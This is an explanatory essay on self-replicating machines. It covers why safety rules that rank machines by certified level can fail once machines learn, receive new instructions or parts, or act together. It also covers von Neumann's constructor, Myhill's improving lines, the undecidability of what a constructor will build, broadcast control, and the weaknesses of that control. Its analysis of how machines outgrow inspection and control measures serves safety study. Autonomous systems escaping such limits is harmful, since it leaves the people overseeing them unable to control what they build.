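# Machines that gain capability after passing certification

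## What certification measures and how a machine can outgrow it

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from parts or raw materials. The mathematician John von Neumann set out the first detailed proposal for one in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Engineers have been interested ever since, mainly because such a machine could turn a small initial investment into a large industry. Space engineers in particular would like to send a few robots to the Moon and have them build the rest there. Others worry that a machine that copies itself without limit could use up materials, energy and land that nobody meant it to use.

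Some safety proposals address this worry by assigning each machine a level and allowing it to build only machines of a lower level. These levels are meaningful only if someone inspects each product, most obviously when it comes off the line. Such an inspection is a form of certification, a check at a stated time and under stated conditions that decides whether anyone may use or sell the machine. But a robot can later learn, receive new software, acquire a larger body, accumulate supplies or connect to a factory, and its original level may then no longer describe it accurately.

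### Why people fear runaway copying

The fear comes from repeated doubling. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026), a paper on self-reproducing patterns in grids of simple computing cells, reports one proposed definition of self-reproduction, in which a system produces on the order of 2^(λt) copies of some object after a time t, for some positive λ, provided that building blocks are available in excess. If λ is one per month, a single machine becomes 4,096 machines in a year and almost 17 million in two. The condition about building blocks matters because a machine that depends on people for its parts stops multiplying when they stop delivering, so the frightening case is a machine that can find its own parts.

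In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace this fear through nearly a century of writing. They quote a 1972 lecture in which the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" whose progeny grow into an industrial complex of any size, and warned that unwise use would offer "a rapid road to ecological disaster". They also retell Philip K. Dick's 1955 story "Autofac", in which automatic factories keep stripping the Earth after the war they served has ended. Although each factory must stay inside its own area, the network of factories has no limit.

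Nothing on the market comes near this. *Artificial life* (2021), a survey of self-replicating systems, still classed factories where robots build other robots as science fiction, but in September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH began production at a plant in Liuzhou that partly fits the description. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, reports that the company's own robots unload, stack and carry the components of new robots there, and that robotic arms do part of the final assembly. However, UBTECH and Siemens built the plant, and none of its robots could set up another. *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, from Science News Explores, describes robots that come closer to self-replication. Amira Abdel-Rahman, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, builds robots that snap magnetic pieces together into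 more robots. People make the pieces, so the roboticist Hod Lipson does not consider runaway replication an issue for these machines, but he adds that later robots might make parts from materials that other robots have collected.

### The lower-level rule

The simplest version of the rule has two levels. Freitas and Merkle suggest keeping replicators inside a controlled factory and having them make simpler products, such as medical devices, that cannot replicate, so customers never receive a replicator.

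Morosoph's undated online journal entry *An Implication of the Zeroth Law of Robotics* gives a version with any number of levels. Morosoph argues that a robot which does not follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics should be unable to reproduce. If it has to build robots, they must be less complex than itself and carry the same restriction. Morosoph reasons that copying produces errors, that errors favouring a robot's survival will spread, and that after enough generations the robots will put themselves and their relations ahead of people.

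*Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mechanism for preventing "grey goo", a scenario in which microscopic robots multiply by accident and consume everything. An ordinary nanobot never copies its own building instructions. It downloads them from a "master nanobot", which holds a master copy in a different format. This master copy is a set of instructions for outputting ordinary copies, and it cannot output another master copy. A new master nanobot must get its master copy from a larger, second-order master, and so on upwards. An error anywhere in the hierarchy can therefore spread to lower machines, but it cannot reproduce itself at its own level, so the faulty line dies out.

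Commenters were unconvinced, and the post's author largely came to agree with them. Thomas Kwa pointed out that error-correcting computer memory already has an error rate a billion times lower than that of human DNA, so with good enough checks, the expected number of errors across all the nanobots that will ever exist might be less than one. Another commenter objected that the hierarchy only moves the problem up a level, because the masters can also go wrong. The author replied that the masters would be fewer and bigger, and so easier to control or destroy, but conceded that checksums (short numbers computed from data and used to detect changes in it) were probably enough.

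That concession looks right for random errors in the instructions, but checksums do not catch errors in construction. C. Phoenix, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, notes that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error, even with an unchanged blueprint. Checksums also place no limit on a machine whose instructions are intact but whose abilities are greater than anyone wanted, and a ranking could still help there. According to the forum post, however, its hierarchy fails if some large change gives a nanobot an entirely new way of replicating the instructions. A random mutation is unlikely to cause such a change, but it is much more likely in a machine that learns or receives new programs from outside.

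### Why every chain of building should end

The rule limits how long a chain of machines building machines can get. Suppose every machine has a whole-number level, each product ranks at least one level below its builder, and machines at level 0 cannot build. The number of builds in a chain then cannot exceed the level of its first machine. A chain that starts at level 5, for example, can pass through levels 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, for at most five builds.

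The argument depends on levels being whole numbers, because if a product need only be slightly weaker than its builder, levels can run 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on forever without reaching 1. The argument also limits only the length of a chain, so a high-level machine could still build any number of products one level down unless something else limits the number of copies.

Generation theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, contains a related formal argument. In *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, Menezes and Kabamba (2008) describe a system by its machines, its resources and a function G, where y = G(x, r) means that machine x produces y from resource r. They sort the machines into nested sets. M₀ contains every machine, M₁ the machines that can produce some machine, M₂ the machines that can produce a member of M₁, and so on. A machine has generation rank i if it belongs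 to Mᵢ but not to Mᵢ₊₁. A machine of rank 0 cannot produce any machine from the system's resources.

The descent follows from the definitions. Suppose a machine of rank i could produce something in Mᵢ. It would then belong to Mᵢ₊₁, and by assumption it does not. So everything it produces has rank i − 1 or lower, and nobody has to impose a rule to make this happen. The exceptions are machines that belong to every one of the sets. If the system has finitely many machines, each of these can start a chain that never ends. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, prove that parents can avoid this decline if and only if their rank meets a certain threshold, which they name after von Neumann, who had suspected that some such threshold existed. (Von Neumann was interested in machines above it, whose descendants could become more complicated, as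 Freitas and Merkle point out.)

Seen this way, the lower-level rule is meant to make strong machines decline, as weak ones do without it. It works only if each machine is classified correctly, and a machine's class can change.

### Capability depends on the surroundings and the date

A machine's generation rank is defined relative to a list of resources, so it can change even when the machine does not. If a machine can produce nothing from the resources on the list, and someone adds a kit of parts from which it can assemble a copy of itself, its rank goes from 0 to the maximum.

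Kabamba and colleagues describe a case in which the machine's control changes. They simulated a simple robot arm, moving in a plane, that assembles another arm from components. A copy counts as a success if its components lie within a set tolerance. Small placement errors grew from one generation to the next until the arms could no longer reproduce. Adding error sensing and feedback control stopped the decline. An inspector who saw only the uncorrected arm would have correctly predicted that its descendants would stop reproducing, but that prediction would not have held after the upgrade.

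*Self-replicating machines and risk*, from the nanotechnology organisation Foresight, compares two imaginary desktop factories whose supplies affect how easily they could copy themselves. Both make the same range of products. One takes in canisters of acetylene gas, makes microscopic building blocks from it and assembles the blocks into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. The block-fed factory could fairly easily be made of blocks, which would let it copy itself. A gas-fed factory would need something like 100 times as much mechanism to copy itself, but it can also build a block-fed one.

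This is awkward for any rule that ranks machines by complexity, as Morosoph's does. A gas-fed factory that builds a block-fed one steps down in complexity, as the rule requires, but the simpler machine is the one that can replicate. The descent argument needs its lowest machines to be unable to build, and low complexity does not guarantee that. Foresight goes further and calls self-replication essentially worthless as a criterion of risk, because a government that wanted the whole technology would learn far more from the gas-fed factory. Two imaginary machines are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but the comparison does show that whether a machine can copy itself depends on what people feed into it.

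*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009) defines the ability to self-replicate as a property of the interaction between a system and its context over time, and treats it as a matter of degree. In its example, snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and abysmally in deep space.

A machine's surroundings also include other machines. Menezes and Kabamba's function G takes one machine at a time, whereas Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, lets a set of machines act together, because several robots might have to work simultaneously to produce a new one. Gitik also allows machines to become parts for other machines once they have done their job. Testing robots one at a time will not reveal whether two that each pass inspection as unable to build may be able to build as a pair.

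Capability here means what a machine can do with given instructions, parts, energy and connections at a given date. Some safety proposals address these surroundings directly. The first development principle in Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, is that artificial replicators must be unable to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016) describes two types of robot that build each other but cannot build their own kind, so their numbers can grow exponentially only where both building programs and all the materials are present. The two types cannot be ranked, since each would have to stand below the other, so the limit on their growth comes from controlling what is around them.

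### Certified level and reachable level

An inspector has to fix all these conditions to measure anything. Kanchwala reports that each finished robot at the Liuzhou plant goes through more than four hours of whole-machine testing and then a visual check from every side. Such tests can establish what a robot does during those hours, in that building, with the software it has at the time. If the inspector expresses the result as a score, that score is the machine's certified level.

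The reachable level is the highest level the machine attains during its working life. An inspector can measure the certified level directly but can only forecast the reachable level, because it depends on software nobody has written yet and equipment the machine has not yet encountered. The machine's later gain is the capability it acquires between its inspection and some later date.

*A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* shows how much the two levels can differ with an example involving three types of robot. Type A can build type B and can convert a B into a C. Type B can neither build nor convert anything. Type C cannot build, but it can convert a B into an A. Suppose one A builds two Bs and converts one of them into a C, which then converts the other into an A. There is now one more A than before, although no robot has built an A. An inspector who checked every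 newly built robot would have seen only Bs, the most harmless type, and would have passed them all. Each new A can repeat the process for as long as parts last.

Conversion by another robot is one way to acquire capability after inspection. Later gains can arrive by five routes:

- The machine learns, so that practice or recorded experience makes its control program better at the same tasks. TechRadar's *'The beginning of The Matrix'* reports that the Chinese robot maker Unitree is developing an AI system meant to let humanoid robots improve themselves.
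- The manufacturer or owner installs new software, which can add a function overnight to machines already at work.
- Someone rebuilds the body, or the machine does it unaided, with extra limbs, tools or modules.
- The machine accumulates resources such as spare parts, stored energy or other machines under its control.
- The machine gains access to outside infrastructure, for example a factory that takes orders or a network that supplies designs.

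Several of these can operate at once, and only physical rebuilding need leave anything for a second inspector to see on the machine itself.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, the first machine stays at level 5. A machine needs at least level 1 to build, and every machine that can build makes exactly two products. Each product's certified level is one below its builder's current level. After inspection, and before the product builds anything, its level rises by a fixed amount g.

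If no machine gains capability after certification, the level falls by one with each generation, from 5 to 0. The five generations of products contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 machines, for a total of 62, and the last 32 cannot build.

If each product gains half a level after inspection, the first two leave inspection at level 4 and reach 4.5 before they build. Their products leave inspection at 3.5 and reach 4. Each generation is then half a level weaker than the one before, and the chain produces 1,022 products over nine generations. In general, if each product gains g levels, the machines of generation n reach level 5 − n(1 − g) by the time they build, and they can build if that level is at least 1.

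| Later gain per machine | Generations | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 262,142 |
| 0.9 | 41 | about 4.4 trillion |
| 1 | no end | no limit |

With a gain of a full level, every product is back at 5 by the time it builds, so the chain never ends, even though every inspection is accurate and every product ranks below its builder on the day it is made. With a gain of 0.9, the descent argument still formally holds because the chain does end, but only after trillions of machines. The exact figures are not important, since real gains would vary from machine to machine and real capability does not fit on one scale. The important result is that the chain's length increases so steeply that a small mistake in estimating the later gain can turn a few hundred thousand machines into trillions.

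The count can be fixed by changing the rule so that each product must rank at least one whole level below its builder's certificate, regardless of what the builder can now do, and no certificate can go below 0. The longest possible sequence of certificates is then 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and a machine with certificate 0 may not build anything. The chain ends after at most five generations and 62 products, for any value of g, because nothing a machine learns or acquires changes its certificate.

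Under the original rule, the last machines stopped because they were too weak to build, but under the revised rule they may be strong enough, and they stop only if they still follow the rule after every upgrade. The certificates also become a poor guide to what the machines can do. With a later gain of 3, the last 32 machines hold certificates of 0 but work at level 3, well above what building requires. With a gain of 10, they work at level 10, twice the level of the first machine in the chain.

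## General-purpose constructors whose capability arrives as instructions or parts

John von Neumann's universal constructor, the oldest design for a general-purpose building machine, can build any machine in some class when it receives the description and the parts. The same hardware can make a bracket one day and a second universal constructor the next without changing, unlike the machines in the worked example, which changed between their inspection and their first build. An inspector who examines only the hardware will therefore learn little about what it will build.

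### Complication and the critical size

Von Neumann used the word "complication" for what a machine passes on, or fails to pass on, when it builds another machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that he described complication but never defined it precisely. He called it "the potentiality to do things", by which he meant the difficulty of what an object can do, regardless of how complex its structure is. A certifier would want to measure something close to this.

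Von Neumann noticed that two opposite beliefs about complication both seem obvious. The first, drawn from factories, is that a machine can only make things less complicated than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it cuts, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as the means to carry it out. *Theoretical Background*, part of NASA's 1980 study of self-replicating systems, calls this belief "necessary degeneracy" and gives the usual illustration: an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line. The second belief, drawn from living things, is that complication can be preserved or increased, since organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, much more complicated ones.

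Von Neumann argued that a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that minimum can build its equals or superiors, and the process can become explosive. For machines made from one or two dozen simple kinds of parts, he thought the minimum was probably in the millions, though he admitted he had no good estimate.

The number depends heavily on what counts as a part. *Theoretical Background* mentions a robot that duplicates itself just by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Nearly all of the new robot's complexity was already in the supplied parts.

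### The constructor, the copier, the controller and the tape

In von Neumann's first version, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He described eight kinds: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The machine catches parts as they drift by, tests each one to identify its kind and joins the right ones in the right order. It follows instructions on a tape made from a chain of girders, where a girder sticking out at the side stands for 1 and the absence of one stands for 0.

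Sayama's *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes the design as three units and a tape. I(X) denotes the tape that describes how to build a machine X.

- The constructor A reads the tape and builds the machine: A + I(X) → A + I(X) + X.
- The copier B duplicates the tape: B + I(X) → B + 2I(X).
- The controller C hands the tape to A, which builds X. It then hands the tape to B, which copies it. Finally it attaches one copy to X and releases the pair.

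The whole machine is V = A + B + C. Given the tape I(X), V produces X together with a copy of I(X). If the tape is I(V), V produces another V with a copy of I(V), and the new machine can repeat the process.

The copier resolves an old objection to self-reproduction, that a machine containing its own description would have to contain a description of that description, and so on forever. The tape describes A, B and C but not itself. The machine uses it once as instructions to carry out and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting it, so it doesn't need a description of the tape.

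Sayama warns that the scheme works only if A can build V, which is far from automatic. Von Neumann ensured this by moving the problem into a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and its neighbours'. William Buckley published a working self-replicator for this grid in 2008. Its body occupies 18,589 cells and its tape 294,844, so about 94 per cent of it is instructions. Even with the tape, it has far fewer cells than the millions of parts von Neumann guessed, although a cell is not quite the same unit as a girder or a muscle.

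### A longer tape and a more complex product

Let P be any other machine, such as a drill or a computer, and give V the tape I(V + P). V builds V + P and attaches a copy of the tape. The product can do everything V can and also whatever P does, and it can make more machines like itself. V is unchanged. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann had always wanted machines that could reproduce and also do arbitrary useful work, with the work becoming more complex as the machines evolved.

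The description of V + P is, by any sensible measure, as complex as V + P, so the added complexity was already in the description. If a builder can read a tape, someone else can supply the information it needs to make its product, so the degeneracy argument is wrong to assume that the builder must already contain all of it. Whether V has built something more complex than itself therefore depends on whether the inspector counts the tape as part of V. An inspector at a factory gate would normally see V without the tapes it will be given later.

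In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall estimates how much a molecular-scale builder and its product could differ in size and speed. His simplest replicator is a robot arm of about 10 million atoms with a receiver for outside instructions. It carries out a million instructions a second and needs about 10,000 of them to place one atom, so it places 100 atoms a second and copies itself in about 28 hours. With different instructions, the same arm could build a factory that has 2 trillion atoms, 200,000 times as many as the arm, and copies itself in two milliseconds.

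A single arm would need more than 600 years to build the factory. Hall has the arm copy itself for 17 generations first, which takes 472 hours and yields 131,072 arms. Together they build the factory in another 42 hours, so the whole project takes about three weeks. These are rough figures for machines that nobody has built, and Hall deliberately chose extreme designs. Still, an inspector who timed the first arm at 100 atoms a second would have measured its speed correctly without accounting for its ability to copy itself.

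Hall also imagines a series of designs in which each machine is 5.8 times as complex as the one before and copies itself twice as fast. Each design would run for two generations and then build the first machine of the next design. The first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50, the third 25, and the series finishes in about a week and a half no matter how many designs it contains. The supply of materials and energy would eventually limit the series, but Hall expects it to run out of designs well before then, since people would need to have all of them ready almost at the start.

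### How much information a product can contain

Algorithmic information theory expresses this dependence on designs as an inequality. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program of about a million bits.

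The inequality follows from two standard facts, both of which *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* lists. A program for a pair of objects need be no longer than the programs for each of them put together, plus a constant. And running a fixed procedure on an object adds at most a constant to its complexity. Let m be a complete description of the machine when it starts, and let u be everything that enters it afterwards, including instructions, parts and sensor readings. If the laws that govern the machine are computable, a fixed program can simulate it and report its first finished product, p. Therefore

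K(p) ≤ K(m) + K(u) + c,

where the constant c depends on the simulator and the physical laws but not on the machine or its inputs.

Suppose the shortest description of a machine is a million bits long, and the machine reads a tape of 10 million patternless bits. The shortest description of what it builds can then be up to about 11 million bits long. If the tape instead repeats the same thousand bits 10,000 times, the tape can add little more than a thousand bits to that description.

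A closed machine takes no input, so K(u) is practically zero and the first product can be hardly any more complex than the machine itself. Later products can be slightly more complex, because the simulator also needs a number specifying which product to output. Specifying the billionth product takes about 30 bits plus a little overhead, so even a very long run raises the limit only slightly. A machine that accepts inputs has no such limit, because K(u) can be arbitrarily large.

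Few useful machines are closed in this sense, because a camera counts as an input, and so does any source of randomness, including random damage to the tape.

The inequality is also hard to turn into a certificate. No program can compute K(x) for every x, although the length of any compressed description gives an upper limit. A more serious problem is that a longer description does not imply greater capability. A million random scratches on a machine's casing make its shortest description much longer without changing what it can do. A single bit of input, meanwhile, can determine whether a machine stops after one copy or continues. Zhang and colleagues suggest Kolmogorov complexity as a formal stand-in for von Neumann's complication, but they do not assume that it provides a single scale for large language models, their own subject.

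### Myhill's line of improving machines

A line of machines can keep improving without taking in new information. The logician John Myhill published this result in 1964, in "The abstract theory of self-reproduction". As Hein and Baxter (2018) state it in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, there is a sequence of machines in which each one builds the next and can prove more theorems than its builder.

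The argument depends on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a list of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be written out by a program, then some true statement about whole numbers cannot be proved from those axioms. A program can read the list and use Gödel's method to write down such a statement.

Now give von Neumann's machine a list of axioms and a program that searches for proofs from them. Its controller follows four steps:

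1. It reads the current list of axioms from its own tape.
2. It works out Gödel's unprovable statement for that list.
3. It writes a new tape, identical to the old one except that the list now includes this statement as an extra axiom.
4. It builds the machine that the new tape describes and attaches the tape.

The child can prove everything its parent could, and it can also prove the added statement in one line, because that statement is now an axiom. It has the same controller as its parent, so it builds a stronger child in turn, and this process can continue indefinitely.

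This requires the first list of axioms to be true. A true list is consistent, so its Gödel statement is also true. That makes the second list true, and the same reasoning applies to each later list. If the first list contained a contradiction, the first machine could already derive every statement, true or false, and no descendant could derive more. The argument also assumes perfect copying, unlimited parts, storage and time, and a constructor that can build every machine in the line.

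Myhill's result is compatible with the information bound. Anyone who has the description of the first machine and the number n can work out the nth machine, so that machine's shortest description grows only about as fast as the number of digits in n. The improvement comes from applying one fixed rule repeatedly, so a cap on the information in a line of machines does not cap what they can do.

The improvement is narrow, since each generation is certain to gain only one new axiom and its consequences. The proof does not show that machines get better at building or at anything else an inspector would worry about. No machine in the line can prove the statement it hands to its child, so the designer has to provide the assurance that the statement is true. *Goedel Machines* describes a more cautious self-improver, which rewrites its software only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It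 has to ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, even if it has unlimited computing power.

Myhill's theorem means that certifiers can't assume a machine without outside help can only build machines less capable than itself. If someone graded Myhill's machines by what they can prove, every product would rank above its builder, so the lower-level rule would forbid the first build. Without that rule, nothing in logic would prevent each machine from building a more capable one.

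### What no general test can decide

No method of inspecting a constructor's design and tape can reveal, for every constructor, everything it will ever build. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether a program will eventually halt. For any program, an engineer could design a constructor that first runs it and then, if it halts, builds a forbidden machine. A test that could always tell whether a constructor will ever build the forbidden machine could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible.

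Sayama recounts Fred Cohen's similar proof about computer viruses. Suppose some program S could always determine whether a program replicates itself. Someone could then write a program that contains S, applies S to itself and replicates only if S outputs "no". Whatever S outputs about this program is wrong. Sayama notes that the same argument works for any other behaviour. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives a more general result, Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any property that some computable functions have and others lack. For programs that modify themselves, Zhang and colleagues prove that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement.

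These theorems rule out only a test that always gives an answer, is always right and covers every constructor with unlimited time and memory. An inspector can give up one of those requirements. For instance, a test could approve only designs that come with a proof of safety and reject everything else, including many harmless machines. An inspector can also find out what a constructor will build within its first million steps by simulating them.

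Finite systems can also be checked. Gitik draws a graph with one point for every possible set of machines, and an arrow from one set to another if the first can produce the second from the available resources. Gitik uses it to find the cheapest set of robots from which a space colony could grow, but the same kind of search could show whether a given set of robots can ever lead to a forbidden one. However, the number of sets doubles with each added type of machine, so ten types give 1,024 sets and thirty give more than a billion. The answer also covers only the machines and resources included in the graph, so a new kind of part requires a new graph.

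A designer can make the inspector's job easier by restricting the tape. Suppose each instruction places one part, and the tape has no loops, no jumps and no way to write further instructions. The constructor then finishes in at most one step per instruction, and a simulation will show exactly what it builds. Myhill's controller has to compute its child's tape, so it could not run on such a machine. However, every new tape needs its own inspection, so certification applies to the machine and tape together.

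### Two factories and three supplies

Checking the tape is not enough if the parts can change, as Hall's example of two desktop factories in the Foresight post shows. The block-fed factory can copy itself, and the gas-fed factory can build a block-fed one, but neither can build a gas-fed factory.

Foresight observes that an engineer and a customer would rank the gas-fed and block-fed factories differently. The engineer would call the gas-fed factory more capable because it does more of the work. The customer buys containers of material for either machine at about the same price and gets the same goods from both, but also gets extra factories from the block-fed one.

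Generation rank, which measures how long a chain of builders a machine can start from a given list of resources, does not settle the matter either:

| Supplies available | Gas-fed factory | Block-fed factory |
|---|---|---|
| Gas only | Rank 1: builds block-fed factories, which then have nothing to work with | Rank 0: builds nothing |
| Blocks only | Rank 0: builds nothing | Maximum rank: copies itself |
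| Gas and blocks | Maximum rank: builds factories that copy themselves | Maximum rank: copies itself |

The gas-fed factory is higher in the first row, the block-fed one is higher in the second, and they tie in the third.

The first row assumes that nobody uses the gas-fed factory to fill containers with blocks. If someone did, block-fed factories could multiply on gas alone, but only as fast as the gas-fed factory made blocks. Since nothing in the system can build a second gas-fed factory, the number of block-fed factories would rise at a steady rate instead of doubling.

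No choice of levels can make the lower-level rule fit these machines. The block-fed factory can copy itself, so a level that matched what it can do would have to be lower than itself. Ranking the gas-fed factory higher does not change this, and ranking the block-fed factory higher forbids a build that the gas-fed one can carry out.

Which factory deserves stricter treatment depends on the danger the level is supposed to control. The block-fed factory does if the danger is runaway copying and blocks are easy to get, while the gas-fed factory does if the danger is the spread of the underlying technology.

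In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall defines a system as self-replicating if the system as a whole makes every kind of working unit it contains, even if materials, energy and control come from outside. A block-fed factory with a supply of blocks is therefore self-replicating, but a workshop with one factory of each type is not, because nothing in it makes the gas-fed factory. Some factories are meant to make more and more of their own parts over time, so a system that is not self-replicating when inspected could become self-replicating later.

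### Designs that cannot evolve

One reply is that von Neumann's machine is needlessly dangerous. He made it universal and able to survive some mutations so that its descendants could evolve, but an engineer who wants a replicator for one job doesn't need them to. The machine only has to build itself and its product, so it can replicate without being universal, as Freitas and Merkle argue.

They also suggest storing the design as a blueprint, which records the parts and how they fit together, instead of a recipe, which lists the construction steps. Von Neumann preferred recipes. A mistake early in a recipe can change everything that comes after it, while a mistake in a late step may only adjust a detail, and this range of effects gives evolution more variation to act on.

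In von Neumann's account of mutation, a random change to the part of the tape that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring sterile. A change to the description of the extra machine P does not impair reproduction, so the offspring inherits the altered P and passes it on. This suggests that a designer could limit the mutations that get passed on by putting very little on the tape beyond what copying requires.

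Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, who argued that mechanical replicators are brittle compared with living ones and that building one able to evolve "would be a distinct and challenging goal". This is plausible given von Neumann's observation that organisms keep working through errors by isolating or bypassing the faulty region, whereas the computers of his day stopped at the first error so that an engineer could find it. But a replicator working far from any engineer will need to tolerate some errors, and Freitas and Merkle also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that "Error tolerance is the root of all evolvability".

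A replicator can be far simpler than von Neumann's universal constructor and still evolve. Christopher Langton's self-reproducing loops are small patterns that copy themselves in a cell grid without a universal constructor. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) reviews 25 years of evoloops, a variant of Langton's loops that evolves by natural selection under deterministic rules. Researchers designed this variant deliberately.

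The larger weakness of a non-evolvable design is that it protects only against accidents. A block-fed factory might never undergo a useful mutation but could still copy itself once its owner loaded the right program and a container of blocks. Narrow hardware offers some protection, because a machine that can grip and place only six kinds of part cannot use a seventh, whatever its instructions. But an inspector would also have to check whether those six kinds are enough to build a better gripper.

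Freitas and Merkle also describe an embedded veto, a switch inside the replicator that blocks copying under set conditions. Their example is a tobacco plant with one gene that stops its seeds from germinating and a second gene that suppresses the first. The plant breeds normally with its own kind, but if it crosses with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the seeds cannot germinate, so the modification does not spread. They add that similar systems in crops have had only limited success.

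### Machines that hold no instructions

The broadcast architecture replaces the tape with instructions sent from a central source to all the replicating machines. As Freitas and Merkle define it, the machines themselves carry no blueprints or assembly instructions. They compare this to the ribosomes in a cell, which make proteins by following messenger molecules from the nucleus. Researchers can block those molecules, and in one experiment doing so cut production of a particular protein by 98 per cent.

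In von Neumann's terms, a broadcast machine is the constructor A without the copier B. Given its own description, A can build another A, but the new machine can build nothing until someone supplies it with a description. The population can still double with every round of instructions, because every machine can follow the same signal, but it stops growing when the signal stops. Hall's 10-million-atom arm works this way. It takes 100 billion steps to make one copy, and if the transmission ends halfway, the copy is left half-built.

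Freitas and Merkle attribute the safety of this arrangement to the physical separation between the replicator and something it needs, which may be information, as here, or a scarce material. Robots in the television contest BattleBots already have a simple version of this, since the rules require a robot's drive and weapons to lose power within one second after its transmitter stops sending a signal.

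This arrangement is attractive for certification because the authorities can keep control of a machine after it leaves the factory. An inspector cannot foresee every set of instructions that people will write in the next ten years, but whoever runs the transmitter can examine each set before sending it. The transmitter is also the most valuable target in the system, because a thief who controls it controls every machine in range. Judging by Hall's figures, even a simple arm could do a lot with the wrong instructions.

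The machines must also be unable to store the instructions they receive. A general-purpose constructor that can build anything in its class can probably build a memory and a copier, so a single broadcast could order it to make a machine that stores its own instructions. Switching off the transmitter would then have no effect on the new machine or its descendants. A broadcast system therefore has to rule out certain products as well as certain senders, which brings back the problem of checking instructions in advance. Restricting the instructions would help, and Freitas and Merkle similarly recommend less abstract instructions, which they say should make replicators safer. A machine that accepts only commands like "move the arm one step left" depends on its controllers for everything, while one that can act on "build a factory" already contains most of the knowledge of how to build one.

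Hein and Baxter's spacecraft designs show how a machine might lose this dependence altogether. Their simpler probe, the Explorer, makes spare parts and instruments from a fixed set of instructions. Their more advanced one, the Philosopher, writes new instructions for itself by studying the resources around it, proposing designs and testing them in simulation or with small prototypes. It could keep building without transmissions from Earth because it could get the information it needed from its own observations.

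## Robots that perform poorly when built and improve by learning

Hein and Baxter's Philosopher probe, which would work out its own building instructions, is only a concept. Robots that improve their own control programs through practice already exist, and some end up performing far better than they did when built. The most detailed measurements of this improvement come from simulated robots that inherit both a body and a control program from their parents.

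### Construction, infancy and working life

Evolutionary robotics is a way of designing robots by breeding them, usually in simulation. A computer generates random designs, scores each one on a task, then combines and mutates the better designs to produce the next generation. Most researchers in the field keep the body fixed and breed only the control program. If they breed both, a child receives one random mixture of its parents' bodies and another of their programs, and the two may not fit. For example, a program that suited a parent with four legs may end up controlling a child with three.

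The computer scientist A. E. Eiben and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2013, which they named the Triangle of Life. Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, describe the stages it gives each robot:

- Construction: the system builds the body and installs the inherited program.
- Infancy: the robot tries out variations of that program on its own body and keeps the best one.
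- Working life: the robot does its task and may reproduce.

The system waits until a robot's infancy is over to calculate the score that decides its chances of becoming a parent, and the robot may not reproduce before then. This keeps a promising body from losing out because it inherited a poor program. Luo and colleagues mention a scheme from other researchers in which a newborn may reproduce at once, but the system may not discard it until it has had time to improve.

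Learning appeals to engineers because it takes much less time than building. Luo and colleagues give an example in which a robot takes 12 hours to make, a new control program takes 10 seconds to compute and install, and a test takes a minute. Making and testing 1,000 new robots would take about 501 days, while testing 1,000 new programs on one robot would take less than a day. Any manufacturer with a similar difference in times has a strong reason to ship a robot and improve its program later.

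### Breeding with and without practice

Luo and colleagues bred simulated robots with and without infancy to measure what it adds. Each body has plain bricks, motorised hinges and a core that holds the battery and controller, and the design process stops at ten modules. Every hinge has a small circuit that makes it swing back and forth. The control program is the set of connection strengths within and between these circuits. The robot steers by slowing the hinges on one side.

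The task was to walk towards a target. Each robot made three attempts of 50 seconds, in directions 120 degrees apart, and the score for an attempt was

F = |β| / (L + ε) × (β / (θ + 1) − 0.01α),

where β is the distance covered in the right direction, L the length of the path actually walked, θ the error in heading, α the sideways drift and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A robot that walks perfectly straight scores the distance it covers, and wandering lowers the score. A robot that gets less than 10 centimetres closer to the target scores zero.

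The team ran each version ten times. Each run had a population of 100 robots and lasted 30 generations, with 50 children per generation. Without infancy, the system scored the inherited program immediately. With infancy, each robot tested 100 programs, and its score was that of the best one.

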